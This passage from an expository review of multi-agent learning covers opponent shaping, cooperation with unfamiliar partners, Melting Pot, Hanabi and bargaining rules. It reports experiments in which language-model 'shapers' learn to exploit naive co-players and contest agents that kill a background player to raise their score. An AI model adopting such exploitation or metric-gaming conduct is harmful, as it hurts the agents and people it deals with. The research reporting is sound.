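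When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. LOLA can also push agents away from stable points where ordinary learning would settle. COLA was designed to make the two agents' assumptions consistent, while another variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, blended LOLA with a steadier look-ahead rule that has convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* describes.

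LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the calculation to a series of updates, with one term for the agent's own later learning and another for the co-players'. In a small zero-sum game, an agent trained without the term for the co-players' learning got worse during training, while one trained with it converged to a winning strategy. Training still required the co-players' parameters or an estimate of them.

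Other methods do without a formula for the co-player's learning. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe two of them, M-FOS (2022) and SHAPER (2024), which treat shaping as a longer game that spans several of the co-player's updates. The shaper learns from its total reward over that period, so it can discover by trial and error which behaviour leads the co-player to learn something useful. For this to work, the co-player has to update often and the shaper rarely.

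### Cooperation from varied training partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division between fast and slow learners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game and can adjust to it while their parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against simple players that followed five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. They had to work out which kind of co-player they faced from the moves alone.

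Agents trained this way learned to cooperate under both a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a new one that uses the sequence model to predict how the game will continue. Each result covers 10 random seeds. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against other learning agents, or if they received a description of the co-player at the start of each game and so did not need to infer anything about it.

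To explain this, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against the random players and found that it moved to the best response to each one within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, cooperating just enough for the frozen agent to adapt by cooperating more. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other, and both became more cooperative.

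The small model above suggests why extortion doesn't survive when both agents try it. If the co-player returns more than half of the agent's cooperation, each unit of cooperation directly lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but brings back more than 1. Both agents therefore gain by reciprocating more.

In this experiment, cooperation depended on the mixture of training partners, which the designers chose. The experiment also used a single game with one obvious form of cooperation, so the two agents pushed each other towards the same outcome. In a bargaining problem, each agent could push for a different agreement, and LOLA agents sometimes fail to cooperate in such games. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to scale to large language models because these already learn in context, but they tested it only on small networks.

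### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models to shape each other using a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. A naive learner was given a description of the game and the result of the last round, and updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The shaper was also given a count of how often each outcome had occurred, and updated only after 100 rounds, by which time its co-player had learned from five batches of experience. After training, each pair played 100 games.

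The table gives average rewards per round. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
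| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost all the time while its co-player kept cooperating. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The shaper's final reward was higher than any Press-Dyson extortion policy could earn.

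The co-player could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it had not found its best response. Perhaps an agent that hardly ever defects gets too little experience of defecting to learn that it gives a higher payoff. A learner that explored more might escape exploitation. The co-player in matching pennies had not found its best response either. A shaper that averages 0.99 wins more than 99 rounds in 100, but its co-player could have broken even by tossing a coin.

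Chicken is the closest of these games to a negotiation. It has two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the drivers disagree about which equilibrium is better. Two naive learners ended up in one or the other, so the average of 2.00 combines a winner's and a loser's results in every run. The shaper consistently imposed its preferred equilibrium by going straight from early in training until its co-player had learned to swerve. These experiments pair a shaper with a naive learner, but two shapers that both refused to swerve would crash.

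Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt. Nine in ten runs with two naive learners ended with both hunting hare, but every run with a shaper ended with both hunting stag. In the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, and it taught the co-player to cooperate. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium became one where the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

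The exploitation results held whether the co-player started out more or less cooperative. Giving a naive learner a summary of the game so far was not enough to produce shaping. But the evidence comes from one small model that answered with a single token in games with two choices per player. The players could not talk, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that make offers, threats or promises in words.

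### Learning to predict a rational co-player

A shaper has the advantage because its co-player learns in a simple way. It is less obvious whether fully rational players can succeed in predicting each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a positive answer in 1993 for players who start with a probability for every strategy they think the others might be using, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this small positive probability the "grain of truth".

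For example, suppose a player is 99 per cent sure that its co-player cooperates at random half the time, and sees only a 1 per cent chance that the co-player plays tit-for-tat. If the co-player does play tit-for-tat, the player's odds on tit-for-tat double every round. After 7 rounds the player thinks tit-for-tat more likely than not, and after 14 it is more than 99 per cent sure. If the player had started with a probability of exactly zero for tit-for-tat, no evidence would have raised it.

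*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains why this result does not conflict with the moving-target problem of the last section, even though both players keep changing their behaviour. In this theory, a strategy is a complete rule for choosing an action after any history, which includes the way a player learns. The player's actions and beliefs change over the game, but the rule that produces them stays the same, so the co-player has something fixed to learn about. However, a player's initial beliefs have to cover the co-player's whole way of learning, whereas LOLA needs only a guess about the co-player's next step.

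Even then, the players learn to predict only what happens. If a seller always asks for half and the buyer always accepts, neither finds out whether the buyer would have paid 60 per cent. The theorem also doesn't specify which equilibrium the players approach, and permanent mutual defection is one possibility. According to *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015), rational learners who care only about the current round converge to an equilibrium of the one-round game, but in some games patient learners cannot settle into repeating such an equilibrium.

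### When prediction must fail

The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. In matching pennies, for example, suppose both players use strategies without randomness, and each gives some weight to the other's true strategy. Each then learns to predict the other's next move almost perfectly and wins almost every round. They cannot both do this, so at least one must have given no weight to the other's true strategy. More generally, Nachbar proved that under some natural conditions, no set of strategies is both broad enough to contain the players' best responses and narrow enough for the players to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids the theorem by dropping one of these conditions, which concerns strategies without randomness.

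Foster and Young (2001) identified a problem with random play in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*. A rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the player who wants the pennies to match also gets a private bonus of 0.02 for playing heads. It is then indifferent only if it thinks the other will play heads with a probability of exactly 0.495. At 0.496 it plays heads for certain, and at 0.494 tails. The other player sees a pattern and changes its own behaviour, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. Foster and Young proved that in some games of this kind, where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, the predictions stay substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, "no matter what learning rule they use", in the words of their working paper's abstract.

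Buyers and sellers are usually unsure of each other's payoffs too, but the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In matching pennies the only equilibrium is for both players to randomize, so a tiny bonus upsets it. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to go straight strictly prefers to swerve, and a bonus of 0.02 doesn't change that choice. Chicken has stable equilibria that players can learn to predict, but each player wants a different one.

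*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* restores Kalai and Lehrer's result by giving all players access to a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what any program will do, including programs that consult the device. The oracle randomizes when a definite answer would make itself false. The paper shows that the grain of truth requirement is not contradictory in principle, but its result relies on a shared device that separately built agents would not have.

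### A guarantee for reasoning agents

Kang studies agents that draw one possible co-player strategy at random, according to their current beliefs, and then play a best response to it. He argues that this suits language models better than exact maximization, because they sample their answers. He proves that from some round onwards, the players' behaviour will be close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof gives no general limit on how many rounds this takes.

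The guarantee requires that all players see every action and that each choose from a finite menu of possible co-player strategies that contains the true one. Play must eventually rule out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response. Kang also excludes a class of games, including rock-paper-scissors, in which Thomas Norman had found that learning and best response remain incompatible. Like Norman, Kang avoids Nachbar's theorem by requiring accurate predictions only about what actually happens in the game.

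He tested the idea on the open language model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, with 20 runs each. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and the score covers rounds 190 to 200. One version of the model simply chose an action, and a second predicted the co-player's next move before choosing. A third followed Kang's method, in which the model picked a strategy for the co-player from the menu and the system simulated the rest of the game to find the best reply.

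A loose measure counts any equilibrium action as a success, including mutual defection. By this measure, all three versions scored 100 per cent, except that the simplest scored 0 in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. When Kang counted only a particular cooperative pattern, his method scored between 99.5 and 100 per cent in all five games, and the other two scored 0. When the players had to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, his method scored between 73 and 79 per cent, and neither of the others scored above 15 per cent in any game.

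These results show that looking beyond the next move helps an agent follow a cooperative plan. But the prompt described the plan and told the players to expect that the co-player might well follow it, so they did not have to choose between rival agreements or guess which one the other would accept. Kang presents this as a test of whether a model can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. Both players were also copies of the same model, with the same instructions and the same menu, which makes it much easier to meet the condition that the true strategy is on the list.

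## Why does an agent that did well in training fail with agents it has never met?

A player in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can learn to predict its co-player only if its initial beliefs give some probability to the strategy the co-player actually uses. Agents that learn by trial and error seldom have explicit beliefs of this kind, but the co-players they train with have a similar effect. The usual training method looks for the policy π with the highest value of

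the average of V(π, σ) over all co-players σ in the training population

where V(π, σ) is the agent's return when it plays with σ. Co-players outside the population don't affect this average, so training does nothing to correct a policy that would be disastrous with them. Common types of co-player also count for more than rare ones. The training population therefore amounts to a forecast of everyone the agent will meet, even if its designers never thought of it as one.

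An agent trained by self-play learns to act as if every co-player will be a copy of itself. A negotiating agent whose training partners always gave way in effect expects strangers to give way too. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy trained to work against a fixed set of co-players could become useless if the co-players change.

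### Two pairs with opposite signals

Suppose one warehouse robot can see which of two loading bays a lorry has reached. It flashes its lamp either once or twice, and a second robot then drives to one of the bays. Both robots get a reward of 1 if it is the right bay and 0 otherwise. Pair A trains in one building, where one flash comes to mean bay 1, and pair B trains in another, where one flash comes to mean bay 2. The table shows the average reward for each combination of first and second robot.

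| | Receiver from pair A | Receiver from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from pair A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender from pair B** | 0 | 1 |

Each pair has a perfect self-play score, but the cross-play score is 0. A receiver that ignored the lamp and tossed a coin would average 0.5 with either sender, so these robots do worse with a stranger than if they had learned nothing about the lamp. The problem doesn't show up in the training records, because both pairs earned the highest possible reward.

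A single planner that controlled both robots would never have this problem. Garrido-Merchán explains that one can treat a game with shared rewards as a one-agent problem in which the agent chooses everybody's actions at once. This gives the right value for the best possible play, but it leaves out which of several equally good combinations of actions each separate agent will choose.

### Hanabi and other-play

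Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Because hints are scarce, good players agree on extra meanings for them.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with a standard self-play method, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one of these new pairs, an agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

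Their remedy, other-play, makes it harder for agents to settle on such a code. In every training game, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each player. A convention that depends on one particular colour stops working, so the agents have to find strategies that work despite the shuffling. In general, other-play maximizes the average return with a partner whose policy the program has relabelled at random, using only relabellings that leave the game unchanged.

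Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and both get a reward if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 in training. But a stranger from another training run has probably settled on a different one, so the expected reward is about 0.11. Other-play agents pull the tenth lever and get 0.9 every time, because it is the only lever a stranger could single out without prior agreement.

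The table gives average Hanabi scores. The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you see only the middle column. With the simplest network design, other-play agents cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but with larger, more complex networks, they developed different strategies and their cross-play scores fell.

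Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, and each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. This cross-play score was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with people, which supports the warning in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* about testing only across seeds.

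Even the other-play agent scored more than six points lower with people than it averaged in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three-player Hanabi. Other-play agents scored 23.98 among themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. The simplest agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that suppresses arbitrary codes, use no conventions and scored higher with Clone Bot than the other-play agents did.

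Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and it works best when the co-player's designer uses it too. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer adopts it, the other can do no better than adopting it too. However, Hammond and colleagues doubt that solutions that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm will help when independent, self-interested companies build the agents.

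### Why chess programs mostly escape

As noted earlier, when two players have directly opposed interests, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. Agents that learned equilibrium policies in separate training runs can therefore play each other without either one's payoff falling.

Let v be the average payoff that player 1 gets at equilibrium. A player 1 from the first run earns at least v against any opponent, and a player 2 from the second run holds any opponent to at most v, so when they meet, player 1 gets exactly v, just as in training. This argument doesn't work for the warehouse robots, because neither code guarantees more than 0.

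In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to choose each move with probability one third. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock, so an agent that follows it gives up the chance to exploit weak opponents.

The guarantee holds only if training comes close to an equilibrium, which may not happen in complicated games. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a map collecting the items they will play. In this game, standard learning agents scored close to random against unfamiliar opponents.

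Agents also have a guaranteed minimum in games with shared or mixed interests, but it is often unattractive. Tossing a coin guarantees the receiving robot an average of 0.5. Hunting hare guarantees 3 in the stag hunt, where cooperation gives each hunter 4. The seller of a used car can guarantee only that she keeps the car. To do better, an agent has to rely on an assumption about its co-player.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

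Leibo and colleagues describe a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers in either case, and traffic should still flow if every car behaves as they do. Melting Pot tests agents on both requirements.

Each test scenario places the agents being tested, called the focal population, in a familiar physical environment, called a substrate, with a background population they have never trained with. The focal agents can't update their networks during the test, but they can remember what has happened so far in the game.

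Leibo and colleagues use three kinds of scenario:

- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. This tests whether their way of cooperating survives newcomers.
- In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority, and usually have to notice and follow the habits of the population they have joined.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

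The designers make the background players mostly by reinforcement learning, rewarding agents for the behaviour they want and sometimes combining the results with simple rules. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One background player cleans only when others do. The main score is the focal agents' average return, rescaled so that 0 is the worst result and 1 the best. The worst result often comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario.

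The 2021 version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each in a selfish form, where each agent maximized its own reward, and a prosocial form, where agents shared all rewards. In versions of the stag hunt and of a game in which two players want to match but prefer different choices, prosocial agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, but with two of the three methods they did much worse with unfamiliar agents. Because they had trained only with cooperators, they had not learned to protect themselves, and defectors exploited them.

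In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. To do well across the whole suite, an agent would have to cooperate or protect itself depending on whom it meets.

The universalization tests, in which copies of one agent filled every role, showed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in training and in the other tests but badly in these, because its agents had specialized and each depended on others to do the remaining jobs.

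*Melting Pot 2.0*, from 2022, expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Trained agents scored close to random on several groups of them, including a set of kitchens where players cook together. In one kitchen scenario, an agent that moved at random did better than any trained agent because, unlike them, it stayed out of the competent strangers' way.

An agent can score low with strangers because it never learned the task. In 2021, for example, no agent had learned to cook even with its training partners. A high score can also mislead. In a game about collecting coins, random players did so badly that every trained agent looked good after the scores were rescaled, although none had learned to cooperate.

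One of the substrates, Allelopathic Harvest, combines a convention with a conflict of interests. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours, and can replant unripe berries in another colour. Eight players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Each berry ripens at a rate proportional to the number of plants of its colour, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. In the time that the mixed field yields one berry of each colour, a field of one colour yields nine berries. For a player who prefers red, the mixed berries are worth 4 points, nine green berries are worth 9, and nine red berries are worth 18.

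In one scenario, four players who prefer red visit twelve who plant green. The visitors do best by helping to plant green, since they are outnumbered and 9 points is better than 4. An agent trained where everyone planted red would have to notice the difference and plant green instead.

### What the Melting Pot contest measured

A 2023 contest used four of the mixed-motive substrates, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, where the organizers tested the entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the best previously published baseline.

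The winner did not use machine learning. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, including rules for telling team-mates from strangers and for finding the shortest path to a goal, and improved these rules by watching how the agents performed. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that this worked partly because the games had fairly simple rules, and partly because the final scenarios resembled the practice ones more than the organizers had intended.

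Successful entries also often left the background players with low returns, and the problem was worse for hand-written rules than for learned policies. In one video from a game about claiming territory, two focal agents together kill the only background player and then divide the land. This counted as success because the ranking used only the focal agents' returns.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later estimated each entry's abilities by comparing its scores with the cooperative demands of the scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well where the scenario didn't call for prosocial behaviour, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. These estimates depend on how people labelled the scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues recommend better labels.

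Generalization to strangers is harder to define when interests partly conflict. An agent that scores well with a stranger in Hanabi has cooperated with that stranger, but in a mixed-motive game it may have exploited or eliminated them. Leibo and colleagues had suggested also measuring the background players' returns, and found that these were higher on average when the focal agents were prosocial. The contest ranked entries on focal returns alone, so entries got no credit for raising the background players' returns.

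The organizers planned a successor contest for language-model agents in a simulator called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps Melting Pot's principle that a test of cooperation should include unfamiliar partners.

### Training with more varied co-players

If the training population acts as a forecast of future partners, an obvious remedy is to widen it. Suppose the receiving robot trains with senders from both pair A and pair B, remembers past deliveries, and learns after each one whether it chose correctly. It has to guess on the first delivery with a sender, but the result shows which code that sender uses. Over ten deliveries it averages 9.5 successes with either sender. A receiver from pair A gets 10 with its own partner and 0 with the other sender.

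If there is only one delivery, the variety in training doesn't help the robot with a stranger, because it has no time to work out the stranger's code. If a sender switched codes after every delivery, a robot that relied on the last delivery would be wrong every time after the first. The wider training population is still a forecast of the co-players the agent will meet, and it can leave out the one it does meet.

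Researchers have several ways to make a population varied:

- Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, keeps copies of agents from different stages of self-play training, so that the learner also meets less skilled partners.
- A method called MEP rewards the population for covering as wide a range of behaviour as possible.
- LIPO and CoMeDi look for agents that do well with themselves but badly with one another, which pushes them towards different conventions.

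The researchers then train a "generalist" with the whole population, and it learns to recognize its partner's convention and follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) points out that every partner in these populations sticks to one convention. The generalist therefore learns always to follow, even when its partner could have switched to a convention that was better for both. The paper gives the example of a new chef, who could either fit in with how the kitchen works or suggest a better division of the tasks.

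ConventionPlay adds partners with a limited ability to adapt. It first trains a population through self-play and tests every agent with every other. Agents that do well and badly with the same partners probably follow the same convention, so it groups them. It then trains each adaptive partner on only some of the conventions. Finally, it trains the main agent with both fixed and adaptive partners. The main agent can't see which kind it faces, so it has to try a better convention for a few moves and watch whether the partner follows.

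The grouping is useful in itself because some conventions are easier to discover than others and can come to dominate a population. In a test with a heavily unbalanced population, Sriraman and colleagues improved scores by up to 40 per cent by giving every convention equal weight in training.

The tests of ConventionPlay used three two-player tasks, in which players have to repeatedly choose the same action, meet at the same landmark, or build an object together with different tools. The table gives average scores out of 100 when every convention had a different value. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven other versions of existing methods, which doesn't always come from the same method.

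| Task | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching actions | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building an object | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Scores with fixed partners are low partly because many of those partners stick to low-value conventions. The difference is largest in the building task, where two adaptive agents often wait for each other to commit. ConventionPlay agents break the deadlock by committing first.

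Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with fixed ones. The loss comes from testing the partner. In the matching game, most other methods adopted a stubborn partner's convention within one to three moves, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six. The loss exceeded 5 per cent in a version of the building task where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners in that version, about seven points below the best rival.

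Other recent methods use varied partners differently. According to Sriraman and colleagues, a method by Ni and colleagues (2026) trains several specialists and chooses among them during play by estimating what kind of partner it faces. Weis and colleagues used the mixture of learning agents and random players described in the last section.

The ConventionPlay tasks have only a few conventions, and the researchers have to choose how many groups the program should look for. All the tasks are also fully cooperative, meaning that partners get the same reward, so an agent that steers its partner towards the most valuable convention helps them both. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that prefers red would use the same skill to try to steer its neighbours away from green.

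### Does a shared language solve the problem?

All these agents learned without words, so one could reasonably argue that the problem is out of date. Two robots with a common language could agree on the meaning of a flash in one sentence. Language models also share many associations before they exchange any messages, because they learned from much the same human writing. Thomas Schelling asked people where they would try to meet a friend in New York if they had not agreed on a place. People can often solve such problems because some places stand out to everyone. Hu and colleagues' version of the problem removes all such shared associations, so the Hanabi results probably overstate how often language-model agents will clash over a convention.

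The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues partly supports the sceptic, because the models rarely failed until the researchers adapted them to different countries' rules. But companies also adapt models to their own procedures, and these differences may not show until two agents have acted on them.

Agents that can communicate in language may still do it badly. In *CoopReflect*, a 2025 paper on cooperative driving, agents based on gpt-4o-mini failed to coordinate effectively when they first met, even when they could send messages. Communication sometimes made matters worse. The agents improved when they learned from past attempts, and most when they discussed those attempts together and worked out explicit rules for who should say what.

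This is weak evidence about current systems, since gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and later models reason far better. Agents that have never met also can't use the remedy, because it relies on rules for talking that the agents developed by training together.

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce coordination failures, and that seems likely for choices like the lamp code. In Allelopathic Harvest, the four visitors could learn straight away from a message that their hosts plant green. But they would still get twice as much from a field of red berries as from a green one, and they could use the same channel to argue for red.

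## Why is agreeing on a division harder than agreeing on a convention?

The two drivers don't care which side of the road they match on, but the visitors in Allelopathic Harvest would much rather match on red. Stastny and colleagues treat both situations as coordination problems, which are games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria. The players reach none of these equilibria if they disagree about which one they are playing. The game is a pure coordination problem if the players have identical interests in those equilibria, and a bargaining problem if their preferences conflict.

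Four small games show what this difference does. In each, two players choose between two options without seeing each other's choice.

| Game | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (left or right) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt (stag or hare) | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 0 for the stag hunter, 3 for the other |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
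| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Bach or Stravinsky is another name for the Battle of the Sexes, one of the games in Kang's experiments. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but Bea prefers Bach and Stan prefers Stravinsky. The table lists Bea's payoff first.

One message settles the pure coordination game, whichever driver sends it, because neither has a reason to lie or to ignore the other.

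### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Both hunters in the stag hunt prefer the stag, so the game is not a bargaining problem. It is still hard because two standard criteria for choosing an equilibrium favor different outcomes. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed both criteria in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, so stag payoff-dominates hare. Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who leaves a joint stag hunt gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who switches to stag when both are hunting hare gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. That is hare, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 1 × 1 = 1 for stag. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant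 choice is also the one that pays more on average if the other player is equally likely to do either. Here stag averages 2 and hare earns 3.

*Playing cooperatively with possibly treacherous partner* (2013), a theoretical preprint, finds that communication restores the efficient outcome in the stag hunt. With the payoffs above, a hunter who secretly plans to take a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. But suppose hares were easier to catch while the other hunter chased a stag, so that a lone hare hunter got 3.5. He would then want her to chase the stag whatever he planned to do himself, so she could learn nothing from his promise.

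Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects a concert. Payoff dominance doesn't apply because no concert is better for both friends. Risk dominance compares the products of what the friends would each lose by switching concerts alone. Each would lose their whole payoff, so the products tie in both the symmetric game (3 × 2 and 2 × 3) and the asymmetric one (4 × 1 and 2 × 2). Game theorists have no agreed general way to choose between equilibria, as *General Social Agents* (2025) notes. To get a single prediction for each of a large set of games, the paper uses a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure.

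### A fair coin and its limits

If Bea and Stan choose separately in the symmetric game, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each going to their preferred concert with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 either would get by meeting at the other's preferred concert.

They do much better if they can both see the same coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They then always meet, and each averages 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other will follow it. This is called a correlated equilibrium, in which the players act on a shared signal. Stastny and colleagues consider the fair coin intuitively the most reasonable answer, since it gives the highest possible total payoff and the same average to both players.

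The coin is also what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each player expects the other to choose it. A symmetric game, unlike his New York problem, can have a focal point that doesn't depend on shared culture. Every outcome that favours Bea has a mirror image that favours Stan, so a solution that treats them alike stands out.

In the asymmetric game, Bach gives Bea 4 and Stan 1, and Stravinsky gives each of them 2. No outcome gives Bea 1 and Stan 4. The fair coin now gives Bea an average of 3 and Stan 1.5. Their total of 4.5 is less than the 5 they would get from Bach, and Stan would get more from Stravinsky. Bea can argue for Bach because it has the highest total, Stan can argue for Stravinsky because it treats them equally, and a third person could still argue for the coin.

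### Four rules for dividing the gains

These arguments correspond to different welfare functions, rules that score outcomes for the whole group. Stastny and colleagues compare four that economists commonly use. To apply them, suppose the friends flip a biased coin and go to Bach with probability p. Bea's average payoff is then 2 + 2p and Stan's is 2 − p. If they fail to agree, both get 0, their disagreement value.

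| Rule | Best outcome under the rule | Best p | Bea, Stan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total, 4 + p | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Highest gain for the player who gains least, 2 − p | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Highest product of the two gains, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) | ½ | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each player could get, here 4 to 2 | ½ | 3, 1.5 |

All four rules choose Pareto-optimal outcomes and are impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which player is called player 1. Stastny and colleagues call these two requirements relatively uncontroversial. They list three more, and each of the four rules breaks at least one.

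One possible requirement is that the choice shouldn't depend on the units in which a player's payoffs are measured. If we multiply all of Stan's payoffs by three, Bach is worth 4 to his friend and 3 to him, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 6. The utilitarian choice switches from Bach to Stravinsky, which now has the higher total, 8 against 7. The egalitarian choice switches from Stravinsky to a coin that lands on Bach 80 per cent of the time and gives each friend 3.6. The other two rules still select the fair coin. This matters for artificial agents because their designers choose the scale of the rewards. But if the payoffs are sums of money, a utilitarian can reply that ignoring the units throws away useful information.

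If we halve Bea's payoffs instead, the asymmetric game becomes 2, 1 for Bach and 1, 2 for Stravinsky, which is symmetric. So the game is asymmetric only if a point for Bea can be compared with a point for Stan. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select the fair coin because they don't depend on such comparisons. Two designers who also did not compare payoffs would find the coin as obvious as before.

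The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule breaks a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the choice between two outcomes shouldn't depend on a third. Suppose the friends could also hear Brahms, worth 1 to Bea and 2.5 to Stan. The most Stan could get rises from 2 to 2.5, so the rule now recommends going to Bach one time in three and Stravinsky otherwise. This gives Bea 2.67 and Stan 1.67, although they never go to Brahms. The other three rules' recommendations don't change, so the four rules now give four different answers. A defender of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can say that what people could have had is relevant to what they deserve.

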